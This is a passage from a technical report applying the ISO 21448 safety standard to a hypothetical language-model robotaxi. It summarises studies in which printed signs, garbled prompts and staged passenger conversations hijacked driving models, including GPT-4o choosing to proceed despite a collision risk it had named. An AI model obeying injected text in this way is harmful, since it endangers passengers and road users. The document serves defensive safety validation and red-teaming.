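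ISO (2019), the specification that the current standard replaced, describes how to search for what it then called "triggering events". Engineers can start from a known limitation of a component and look for scenarios in which that limitation would be hazardous. In parallel, they can start from road conditions and foreseeable misuse and look for limitations that these would expose.

Language models tend to follow instructions in any text they receive. An engineer on the robotaxi project who knows this would list the places where a car encounters text, such as roadworks boards, adverts on lorries and messages to passengers. A colleague who starts from roadworks would list cones, temporary lights and boards that the crew forgot to take away, and check how the model responds to each. Both would find the false roadworks board, but probably only the engineer who started from the model's weakness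 would think of a slogan on a T-shirt.

The 2019 text sets two conditions for accepting a response without further changes. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the validation target, the test result that would show the risk to be acceptable, and no scenario may be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. ISO's example is a structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake excessively. A fleet average would hide this problem if few cars pass the structure. It would also hide a false board that made one robotaxi take the wrong turn every day on its regular route.

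### Methods for finding triggering conditions

The simplest method is to go through a list of factors. For sensors, the 2019 list includes weather, glare, poor reflection and interference from other vehicles' radar. One example is a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. For algorithms, the list includes road infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users, and situations such as a construction site or driving the wrong way. Engineers can also vary each environmental input over its possible range.

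Searching for triggering conditions works well when the inputs have fixed types. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied the standard to a conventional trajectory planner for German motorways. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner receives a map with traffic signs and speed limits, a list of nearby objects with predicted movements for the next six seconds, the car's own state with a maximum error for each value, and a requested lane and speed. Wind, temperature and road friction all have stated limits. An engineer can therefore check what happens at the edge of each input's range, one input at a time.

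Conrad and Schildbach also assume that the map data is always accurate. That is reasonable for a planner developed separately from perception, but for the robotaxi it would exclude the problem under study. In their design, another module decides whether a board is a valid traffic sign before the planner receives any input. The robotaxi's model receives the image itself, including the words on the board, and there is no list of ranges that covers words.

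According to guidance from the University of York, checklists and brainstorming have not proved particularly effective for self-driving systems, because there are too many situations to consider. The most common choices are HAZOP, which combines parts of a system with guide words to find possible deviations, and STPA, which analyses control actions and feedback. Guide words such as "more" or "late" are easier to apply to a braking force than to a sentence, so STPA is probably more useful here. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on using STPA to find triggering conditions, points out that ISO 21448 names the method and illustrates it in an annex.

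For the robotaxi, an STPA analyst would draw the driving model as a controller that steers the car. The route planner and the passenger give it instructions, and the cameras give it feedback about the road. The analyst then asks when each steering command would be unsafe, and why the model might issue it anyway. The false board enters the diagram as feedback, but if the model acts on it, the board works as a command from a controller missing from the diagram. This finding is useful because it describes the weakness whatever the board's wording. However, the analyst can't use STPA to predict which boards the model will act on, so the team still has to test them.

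Statistical methods can help find conditions that nobody thought to list. In a thesis on highly automated driving, Adee notes that ISO 21448 refers to traditional methods such as fault trees. Adee, Gansch and others developed an alternative that starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how conditions such as rain or distance affect the probability that a sensor performs well. Experts draw the network, and the probabilities come from recorded data. A hypothesis test then picks out scenes where the sensor's performance would be very unlikely if the network were right. The experts examine those scenes for a condition they missed, add it to the network and repeat the test.

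Used on the robotaxi, this method might pick out a group of junctions where the car chose an odd path for no reason in the network. If all the images contained a board, a reviewer could notice that. The pattern would be harder to notice if one scene had a board, another a lorry advert and a third a banner, and all they shared was a sentence in the imperative. The method also needs recordings that contain such text, and the available recordings may not include hostile text.

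*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) refines the causal model in ISO 21448. The refined model, STEAM, describes errors as sequences in time, because missing an obstacle once may be harmless while missing it repeatedly on approach can cause a collision. The accompanying method, MoSAFE, works backwards from hazardous vehicle behaviour to the sequences of errors in a component that would produce it. Sequences matter for the false board because the robotaxi plans a new path several times a second, so a single left-turning path would hardly move the car. The car would enter the one-way street only if the model kept choosing the turn as the board got closer and the view changed, and a test on one photograph cannot show whether it would.

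Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically, and proposed a tool that links scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres in a formal vocabulary. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. The second gap may matter more for a car that interprets written text, because someone has to decide what the car should do when a handwritten sign contradicts the map, and this can't be determined by testing the camera.

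AI can also take over part of the search. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write scenario layouts that a simulator runs. If a layout leads the navigation software to violate a safety boundary, the tool flags an unknown unsafe scenario and saves the layout so that engineers can reproduce it. The paper's examples of triggering conditions are physical, such as clutter, a hidden object or a narrow passage. A similar tool could also vary the words on boards, which language models would be good at supplying. But the team would need a way to judge the results, because a simulator can detect a collision but cannot determine whether the car should have obeyed a board unless someone has specified which boards the car must obey.

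### The false board as a triggering condition

Applied to the false board, the analysis could produce an entry like this:

- Triggering condition: the robotaxi approaches the junction and can read a board that is worded as a traffic instruction, while the road ahead is open and the street on the left is one-way towards the car.
- Functional insufficiency: the model does not separate instructions from things it merely reads. The specification also fails to define whose instructions the car may follow.
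- Hazardous behaviour: the car turns left and drives against the traffic.

As with Alpamayo, the robotaxi's model has no separate, protected channel for commands. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey mainly about robots, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain that the language model inside a VLA brings general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, but also the known weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection and jailbreaks.

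The entry fits the standard's definitions fairly easily, since ISO allows the scenes in a scenario to include traffic signs and the vehicle's occupants. If the model's trajectory goes straight to the steering, the weakness can cause the wrong turn by itself. If another component checks the path against a map of one-way streets, the car takes the wrong turn only when the map is wrong too.

To confirm the entry, the team could drive past the junction with the board removed, with a blank board, with a board of the same size that lists a shop's opening hours, and with the original wording. If the car turns only when the board has the original wording, it is responding to the words. If it also turns at the blank board, the model may have learned that large boards near fences mean a diversion, and the team should rewrite the entry.

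### When the meaning is the trigger

The 2019 specification has an example that looks similar to the false board. Some places warn drivers with a drawing on the road of a child running into the street, and a vision system may brake for it. ISO suggests checking how the image moves as the car approaches, or using radar, to detect that no child is there. Such checks would not help with the false board, because it really is at the junction and radar or lidar would detect it. A genuine closure notice might have the same size, colour and position. It would differ in what the words mean and whether anyone had the authority to put them there, which no sensor measures.

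*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed text can take over a vehicle's decisions. The researchers, at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, used two general-purpose vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5. Both drove through DriveLM, which asks the model questions about six camera images to get a high-level command, such as to brake or turn left. Software searched for sign wording and colours that would make the model give the attacker's chosen command. The driving tests used real street photographs with the signs added digitally. In a further test, the researchers placed printed signs near a small robotic car while another one blocked its way.

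The results below are the percentages of trials in which the model output the attacker's command. The search for wording had not used any of the photographs in these trials.

| Setting | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| Street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 |
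| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 92.5 |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The sign has a large effect on GPT-4o. Its effect on InternVL2.5 with the street photographs is much smaller than 51.3%, because the model gave the attacker's command in a third of the trials with no sign present. The sign added about 18 percentage points, and both figures varied by about 15 points between runs.

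The models appear to have responded to the signs' meaning. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. In one test with the robotic car, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but its instruction was to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model gave the text more weight than the danger it had identified, which is the insufficiency in the false-board entry. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's greater success on GPT-4o to its better text recognition, so a model that recognises text better is not necessarily safer.

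These experiments were small, with just over one hundred images across the driving and drone tasks together. For the street photographs, the "correct" command was whatever the model answered most often in eleven runs without a sign, so nobody independently judged how the car should drive. Both models date from 2024 and neither had special training for driving. The only test in which the vehicle's decisions changed what it saw next involved a simulated drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. (Attacks on language-based driving models go back at least to 2024, when Zhang and colleagues published a visual attack on an earlier generation of them, which Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, list among previous work.)

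### When small changes in the text matter

If the team writes one entry for all boards that falsely order a turn, it will cover some boards that fool the model and others that do not, for reasons that may not be apparent to a person. Burbano and colleagues show a sign that failed and then succeeded with the same words in slightly different colours. On street photographs where the attacker wanted GPT-4o to drive on, a sign with suitable words in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 84%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the researchers do not yet fully understand why the appearance matters.

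Teymoorianfard and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity in models built for driving. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which write out their reasoning before producing a trajectory. They kept the camera images the same and altered only the surface of the text input, by changing capital letters, scrambling words or adding character errors. A person would still have understood the text. Faulty speech recognition or text processing could produce similar errors without an attacker.

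One experiment used 195 recorded driving samples and tried altered versions of the text on each until one worked or the attempts reached a limit. The altered text changed the overall meaning of the reasoning in 84% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 42% for Alpamayo 1.5. It moved the predicted path significantly further from the recorded one in 34% and 12% of samples, respectively.

In a second experiment, the models drove through 50 clips in a simulator, with one random alteration each time the model ran. The car's path deviated enough to count as a success in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. In a simulator, the model has to drive on from wherever its last decision put the car, so small deviations can build up in a way that a recording cannot reproduce. The two experiments also measured success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. With only 50 clips,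 the 72% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Most surprisingly, requests for bad driving had little effect on either model when the text was clean, while garbled requests with a harmless meaning had a large effect. This is almost the reverse of what happened with the printed signs. The reason may be that Alpamayo normally receives much the same request every time, so it has learned little about following different requests, but misspelled text is unlike anything in its training. The robotaxi team should not assume that hostile requests will have little effect on its own model, because it is deliberately training that model to act on what passengers ask for.

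Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried a simple filter that tidies the text and replaces misspelled words with the nearest ones from a small fixed vocabulary. It cut the success rate for altering Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 84% to 43%. The filter suits an input that is nearly always the same sentence. But a passenger who can ask for anything would soon use words outside the vocabulary, and replacing those could change the meaning of the request.

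The difficulty with ISO 21448 is deciding how broadly to define a triggering condition. An entry for one exact board in one exact colour is precise but useless, because the next board will be slightly different. An entry for "any board with a false instruction" covers many boards that cause no harm. The team could instead define a class of inputs and attach a rate to it, such as the share of boards that make the car turn. That rate depends on how the testers choose their boards. It might be 1% for boards worded the way road crews word them and 80% for boards that software has optimised against the model, and both figures would be correct for their class.

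The model may also respond differently to the same input, which is why Burbano and colleagues ran each photograph eleven times to establish the normal answer. The 2019 specification already lists non-deterministic behaviour among the algorithm limitations to consider, so a triggering condition need not cause unsafe behaviour every time. A single test in which the car drives past the board correctly is therefore weak evidence that the entry is wrong.

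### When conditions build up in a conversation

A passenger's remarks can also trigger hazardous behaviour together when none of them would alone. For example, a passenger might ask the robotaxi for a quicker route, mention ten minutes later that their partner is in labour, and then ask the car not to wait at an empty crossing. The model might refuse the last request if it came first, but agree to it after the other two remarks.

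ISO's definition of a triggering condition allows for conditions that build up gradually, but it gives the team no guidance on what to record when a conversation leads to unsafe behaviour. The last remark alone is not the triggering condition, since the model would normally refuse it, and the whole transcript is too specific to be useful because it will never occur again.

It would probably be better to describe the condition by the state the conversation has produced, for example "the model has accepted a claim that traffic rules do not apply to this trip". Many conversations lead to that state, and testers can start from it and vary the next request. The weakness is that the team must be able to tell when the model is in that state, and its output may not be a reliable guide.

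The published driving tests cover only part of this problem. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark with eleven kinds of corruption, each applied to 250 driving scenarios totalling 5,689 frames. Six, such as fog, snow and darkness, affect the sensors, and five affect the text prompt. They report 64,559 trajectory predictions per evaluation, although eleven times 5,689 is 62,579. Three of the text corruptions resemble things that could happen in a robotaxi: a direct command from the driver, a confusing conversation in the cabin, and malicious text from an attacker.

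The table gives the collision rate among valid predictions, in percent, with the number of invalid predictions out of 5,689 in brackets. The last row is a version of RoboDriveVLM that Liao and colleagues adapted to corrupted inputs.

| System | Clean prompt | Driver's command | Cabin conversation | Malicious text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.35 (5) | 0.29 (101) | 0.22 (673) |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 (37) | 0.55 (2,919) | 0.60 (2,490) |
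| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14 | 0.23 (0) | 0.15 (0) | 0.10 (2,916) |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.14 | 0.13 (0) | 0.13 (0) | 0.12 (32) |

Malicious text mostly stopped the models from producing a usable trajectory, and there is little sign that it steered them into collisions. RoboDriveVLM's collision rate even fell, but only because Liao and colleagues could not count collisions for the 2,916 frames without a valid path. They therefore use a score that penalises invalid outputs:

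score = (collision rate with corruption / clean collision rate) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs).

The penalty can at most double the score. RoboDriveVLM failed to produce a path in more than half of the frames with malicious text and still scored 101%, almost the same as with a clean prompt. A safety team would want to know what the car does when the model produces no path. If it stops in a fast lane, the malicious text has triggered hazardous behaviour even though the model never output a dangerous manoeuvre.

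Accidental damage to the prompt increased collisions more than the attack did. When Liao and colleagues deleted words to imitate lost data, RoboDriveVLM's collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.63%, and a camera-only version's rate rose from 0.18% to 1.10%. In the robotaxi, a comparable fault would be a speech recogniser dropping the word "don't". This is a conventional SOTIF problem, and the team should not neglect it in favour of more striking jailbreaks.

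GPT-4 wrote the cabin conversations in this benchmark, and the researchers added them to the prompt as text. They test how a model handles distracting talk, but not what happens when a passenger responds to its refusals and tries again. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions, using a shared base model, so the original systems might behave differently.

### From a changed answer to a hazardous manoeuvre

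These experiments all show that text can change a driving model's output. In ISO's terms, most of them demonstrate an output insufficiency, but not hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. DriveLM produces a command such as "turn left", which may be safe or deadly depending on the traffic. The RoboDriveVLM tests compared predicted paths with recorded driving, and no car followed the predicted paths.

With altered text, changes in Alpamayo 1's reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its path. In the recorded samples where altered text had worsened the path, the collision rate was 15.6%, 5.8 percentage points higher than with clean text. In the samples where it had changed the overall meaning of the reasoning, the collision rate was 7.7%, slightly lower than with clean text. An engineer who searched for triggering conditions by reading the model's explanations would therefore record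 many harmless conditions and miss some that led the car off course.

Alpamayo 1.5, which was further trained with reinforcement learning, was harder to disrupt, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that successful changes to its reasoning reduced safety more consistently than in the older model. In the simulator, successful changes often introduced new incidents for both models, and cars that would have left the road or entered the wrong lane anyway did so sooner. This is the strongest evidence of the three that altered text can lead to hazardous behaviour.

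A correct trajectory can also be hazardous if it arrives too late. Alpamayo 1 takes longer to respond when it generates more reasoning, and altered text made the reasoning substantially longer in 25% of the recorded samples (10% for Alpamayo 1.5). The team's tests should record response times as well as trajectories, or they could miss triggering conditions that delay the car's reaction without changing its decision.

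Alpamayo is the closest to an industrial system of the models in these experiments, but it is still a model for other companies to build on. A production robotaxi would add maps, fallback functions and other checks, some of which might stop the wrong turn. The experiments are a good reason to add the weakness to the robotaxi's list, but the team has to test its own model within the complete vehicle to determine whether the robotaxi's response is acceptable.

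Even with those tests, a team that judged the response by probability alone would still need to estimate how often its cars will encounter such boards. The condition about systematically unacceptable scenarios doesn't depend on that estimate. If the robotaxi turns into the one-way street every time it passes this board, the team has to change the function, however rare such boards are.

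## Estimating the risk from inputs nobody has thought of

Even if the robotaxi team retrains its model until the car drives past the false "ROAD CLOSED" board, and deals with every other triggering condition on its list, the car will still meet texts and requests that are not on the list. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 covers these unknown hazardous scenarios, and the developer has to show from validation results that the remaining risk from them is acceptable. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes this step as an exploration to uncover such scenarios. If the risk is too high, the developer modifies the system and tries again.

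The evidence has to be statistical, because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has identified. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that, under the standard, the size of Area 3 represents the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, not their risk. A thousand rare scenarios may pose less risk than one that occurs every day. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) count 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk, but find no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

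### From acceptable risk to a test distance

The team first needs an acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists ISO 21448's principles for choosing one. The team can reduce the risk as far as is practicable, show that the system prevents more harm than it causes, match the safety of a comparable existing system, or compare the risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. In the standard's example for emergency braking, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The team gets the collision rate from traffic statistics and can add a safety factor.

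RAND, an American research organisation, cites 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per kilometre. The examples below use a target of the same order of magnitude, 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per kilometre. This is rather strict, because most wrong turns are not fatal.

A human benchmark for false boards is harder to find. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft UN rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A careful human might well obey a convincing false board too. But traffic statistics count collisions and don't show how often false boards mislead drivers, so the team has no obvious figure to match.

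The validation target turns the criterion into a test result, such as a distance without any hazardous event. Suppose such events occur independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of getting through a short stretch of length d without one is about 1 − λd, and multiplying these chances over n kilometres gives

P(no event in n km) = e^(−λn).

To exclude a rate of λ at 95% confidence, the team drives far enough that a car with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

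e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For a target of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, n is 3 × 10⁸ km. A hundred test cars, each driving 500 km a day, would need more than 16 years to cover that distance. The 95% confidence level means that a car that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a car that passes is safe with 95% probability.

One hazardous event fails the test. The team can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass. To allow one event, the team has to decide that before the test starts and drive about 4.7/λ.

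Most test programmes can't cover these distances, but a large fleet in service can. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the factor of three to New York's taxis, which had one critical crash per 134 million miles. The test would take about 400 million miles, and the taxis drove 941 million a year. Waymo had driven 170 million driverless miles (about 270 million km) by the end of 2025, close to the distance in the example. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025) cites two aerospace analyses of this limit on testing, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, that predate the work on cars by almost a quarter of a century.

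According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested about as much test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems, although the distance given by the formula would be infeasible. The paper rates ten ways of reducing the distance and concludes that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

One of the ten looks promising for forgotten roadworks boards. It splits the rate into two factors:

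rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the trigger × probability of the behaviour when the trigger is present.

Suppose recordings from ordinary cars show, at 97.5% confidence, that a car encounters a misleading board at most once in 100,000 km. The robotaxi then meets the target if it obeys fewer than one such board in 1,000. About 3,700 trials without a wrong turn would show this at 97.5% confidence, for a combined confidence of at least 95%. The estimate holds only if the trials use boards like those on the road and the frequency of such boards doesn't change.

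### Estimating how much is still unseen

A count of hazardous events does not include the text that the test cars processed. Suppose the team also logs every text the cars encounter and sorts the texts into kinds. Estimating the probability of each kind by its frequency in the log assigns zero probability to every kind that has not yet appeared, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains.

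The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a better estimate, which according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) came out of their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The chance that the next item is of a new kind is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of items seen).

A text in the log is of a new kind compared with the other texts exactly when it is the only one of its kind. The share of such texts therefore shows how often a text is of a new kind compared with a log of nearly the same size. If the log has 10,000 texts and 400 are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next text is of a new kind is about 4%.

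*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n texts, so the typical error with 10,000 texts is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

However, the answer depends on what the team counts as a kind. Nearly every handwritten board is new if each exact wording is its own kind, but if "board that orders a turn" is one kind, the car will soon have encountered nearly every kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strong this effect is, using data from body-worn motion sensors and hospital records rather than cars. In sensor recordings of two people, sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, and adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. The paper calculates this from observed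 frequencies, which give unseen kinds no weight, so the true share may be a little higher.

A sensible-looking list of input types can also leave out what matters. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) illustrates this with a model of two planets that fails because it omits a third. For the robotaxi, a log sorted by wording would leave out colour, which Burbano and colleagues found can determine whether a sign works.

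The 4% also doesn't measure danger, since most new texts are harmless. Suppose the car reads ten texts per kilometre, of which 0.4 on average are of a new kind. To stay within the target of 10⁻⁸, at most one in 40 million of these new texts may lead to hazardous behaviour. The team can't show that from a log of 10,000. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether to keep collecting, because if it stays at 4% as the log grows, there is still a lot of unfamiliar text on the road.

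### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman argues that a developer may never find enough of the unknowns. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles, on average, and are each tested for a billion miles.

| | Few frequent surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
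| Share of kinds found in testing | all, about ten times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those found | unlimited, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two cars perform equally well at the start, but a billion miles of testing and repair barely improves the second one. Statisticians call the distribution of the second car's surprises heavy-tailed because its many rare kinds add up to a large share of the total. The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the cars because it depends on how many kinds of surprise turn up only once. The first car's test would produce hardly any such kinds, while the second's would produce about 990 among roughly 1,000 surprises.

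*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to SOTIF. Under ISO 21448, developers find and fix triggering conditions one after another. If the tail is heavy, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence may cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise holds that developers cannot ignore the chance that substantial risk remains after release.

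It is still unclear how heavy the tail is for a car that processes written and spoken language. Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The answer depends largely on whether 100,000 misleading boards would each expose a different weakness or all expose the same one. If they all expose the same one, a single improvement could remove most of the tail.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is sceptical about this. Many edge cases combine ordinary things in a way that changes what the car should do. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be leaning on a fixed sign, or may be a road worker about to turn a handheld one round. Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably fixes a known problem, citing a March 2026 report on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that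 end-to-end learning makes unwanted behaviour hard to correct, but presents this as speculation. If this is right, developers may find a surprising input and still struggle to correct the car's response to it, and the last row of the table above is too optimistic.

### When someone publishes a wording

The zero-failure formula and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future driving will resemble the test. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and the estimate assumes that the next text comes from the same mix as the logged ones. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. On that view, Waymo's 270 million km can't be treated as a single test of its current software. An attacker can also break the Good–Turing assumption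 by deliberately changing the mix of texts.

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain wording makes the robotaxi turn the wrong way half the time, and that cars meet it by chance at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per kilometre. In a test of 3 × 10⁸ km, the expected number of encounters is 0.3, so the probability that no test car meets the wording is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. If none does and the test record is clean, the team can reasonably release the car on that evidence. In a fleet that drives 4 million km a day, the wording would then cause a wrong turn about once every 500 days.

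Then someone finds the wording and publishes it, and people put it up at ten junctions. If 1,000 equipped cars a day pass each junction and half of them obey, the fleet makes

10 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5,000

wrong turns a day, which is 1.25 × 10⁻³ per kilometre. This is 125,000 times the target. Neither the car nor the words have changed since the test. The table also includes a much feebler attack.

| | Wrong turns per day | Per km | Compared with the target |
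|---|---|---|---|
| Wording met by chance | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one twentieth |
| Target | 0.04 | 10⁻⁸ | equal |
| One junction, ten cars a day, 1% obey | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 times |
| Ten junctions, 1,000 cars a day each, 50% obey | 5,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 125,000 times |

A single board that hardly ever works, on a road that few of the cars use, is enough to miss the target, so the conclusion does not depend much on the large numbers in the last row. It also holds if some wrong turns cause no injury. ISO 21448 lets a developer allow a higher rate of hazardous behaviour if only some of it leads to harm, but an attacker can choose a junction where oncoming traffic makes harm likely.

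An operator would presumably notice and stop the fleet well before the end of the first day. But at 5,000 wrong turns a day, or one every 17 seconds, about 200 would still happen if the operator took an hour to respond.

Robotaxis with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) also fail together because they share the same weaknesses. If a board misleads one human driver, the next may still be suspicious, but a board that misleads one of these cars can mislead the others. The zero-failure formula's assumption that failures are independent is then wrong, even if the long-run average is right. The target allows 0.04 wrong turns a day, so one day with 5,000 of them would use up the allowance for 342 years. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) identified this problem before driving models read text. A developer who argues that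 unhandled edge cases are too rare to cause losses has to address their "correlated activation".

Koopman's 100,000 heavy-tail surprises stay rare and are hard to find, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then make it common. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) noted that future adversaries could create novel unusual events or strike while one is happening. The Good–Turing estimate gives no protection, because it covers the total probability of everything unseen and doesn't show which unseen wording would work.

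### Rating attacks instead of counting them

A security engineer could object to assigning the wording a probability at all. ISO/SAE 21434 instead has analysts rate how feasible an attack is, and a clean test drive does not improve that rating. This avoids the error in the example, provided the team rates the effort of copying a published attack. The 2025 ratings by Nassi and colleagues and the 2026 ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues help a team decide what to fix first, but a rating of "high" does not show whether 10⁻⁸ per kilometre is achievable.

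The team can get further by working backwards from an assumed attack. If 10,000 cars a day pass hostile boards at ten junctions and the fleet may make only 0.04 wrong turns, the model may obey at most four hostile boards in a million. The team should record the assumed attack as a judgement, but engineers can test whether the model meets the resulting limit. Measured success rates for attacks on today's driving models run to tens of percent, far above that limit.

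### Searching for unknown scenarios

A developer can generate unknown scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers to test beyond a fixed list of scenarios and beyond the values recorded in databases. The duty covers "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and it is arguable whether that includes a sentence that only an optimiser would find.

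Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers on generating driving scenarios and concluded that no existing technique produces scenarios that meet the requirements of ISO 21448. Most methods derive scenarios from recorded driving, so they miss situations that the recordings lack. Others combine building blocks systematically, rely on experts, or search for the settings the car handles worst.

The review also describes a common five-level structure for scenarios: the road, its equipment such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and the weather. The false board fits into this structure, but its wording is at most a detail of the second or third level, and a passenger's remarks don't fit anywhere. A scenario generator could therefore cover all five levels thoroughly without varying any wording.

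Burbano and colleagues attacked driving models using software that searches through different wordings. A search like this can find the published wording before an attacker does, but driving 300 million km probably would not reveal it.

But a search deliberately favours bad cases, so the share of generated scenarios that end badly is not the rate of bad outcomes on the road. To estimate that rate, the team has to know how often each scenario occurs in real driving, which for a hostile board again depends on the attacker. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* raises doubts even for ordinary traffic. It rates virtual test driving well for giving a measurable reduction in distance but poorly for readiness, and marks down routes chosen for their many hazards on both validity and readiness.

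### What red-teaming can show

In red-teaming, a developer has people or software attack its own system. If the robotaxi's red team tries 3,000 wordings and none makes the car turn, the zero-failure formula gives a success rate below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. But if the true rate is just under 0.1%, an attacker who makes another 3,000 attempts of the same kind has about a 95% chance of finding a wording that works. The attacker needs only one success, and a program with a copy of the model can make 3,000 attempts overnight.

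Red-team results are therefore more informative when they state how much effort the testing took. Teymoorianfard and colleagues came close to doing this in 2026 by limiting the number of attempts on each driving sample. Their results are good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to disrupt than Alpamayo 1, but they don't show how either model would fare against an attacker with a hundred times as many attempts.

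The Good–Turing estimate can also give the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind. If a team sorts 200 successful attacks into kinds, and ten of them are the only one of their kind, that chance is about 5%. This suggests that these testers, with these tools, are running out of ideas. The team could bring in different testers when the estimate falls below a chosen level. The estimate would not apply to outsiders using other methods, and there appears to be no published estimate of this kind for texts that make a driving model misbehave.

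### Bounding what the whole vehicle can do

In the most convincing reply, the team assumes that the model obeys the board and asks what the rest of the vehicle would let it do, rather than estimating how often hostile text succeeds. In the worked example, the model orders 5,000 wrong turns a day. Suppose a separate component that cannot read text checks each path against a map of one-way streets. To keep the fleet within 0.04 wrong turns a day, that component may miss at most eight wrong turns in a million. About 375,000 simulated trials without a miss would support that rate at 95% confidence, which is far more practical than 300 million km. The result holds whatever the board's wording.

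ISO 21448 allows a similar argument for redundant channels, as long as they share no weakness. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that showing they share none takes detailed knowledge of the system's internals. A second language model would be a poor checker, since the same sentence might cause both models to fail.

Even with independent components, an average over all streets is not enough. If the map is wrong at one street in a million, random trials will rarely include that street, but an attacker who discovers the error can put every board there, and the checker will miss all of them. The team would have to show that the bound holds at each junction where the cars drive, or keep the cars away from junctions where it can't show this.

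The 2025 and 2026 experiments on driving models do not provide such a bound, because they measured the models' outputs and not which of those outputs a separate checker would have allowed. The bound may also be hard to state for some behaviour. A checker can use a map to rule out driving the wrong way up a one-way street, but not to rule out stopping in a live lane, because the car sometimes has to stop there.

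## Writing safety requirements when inputs cannot be listed

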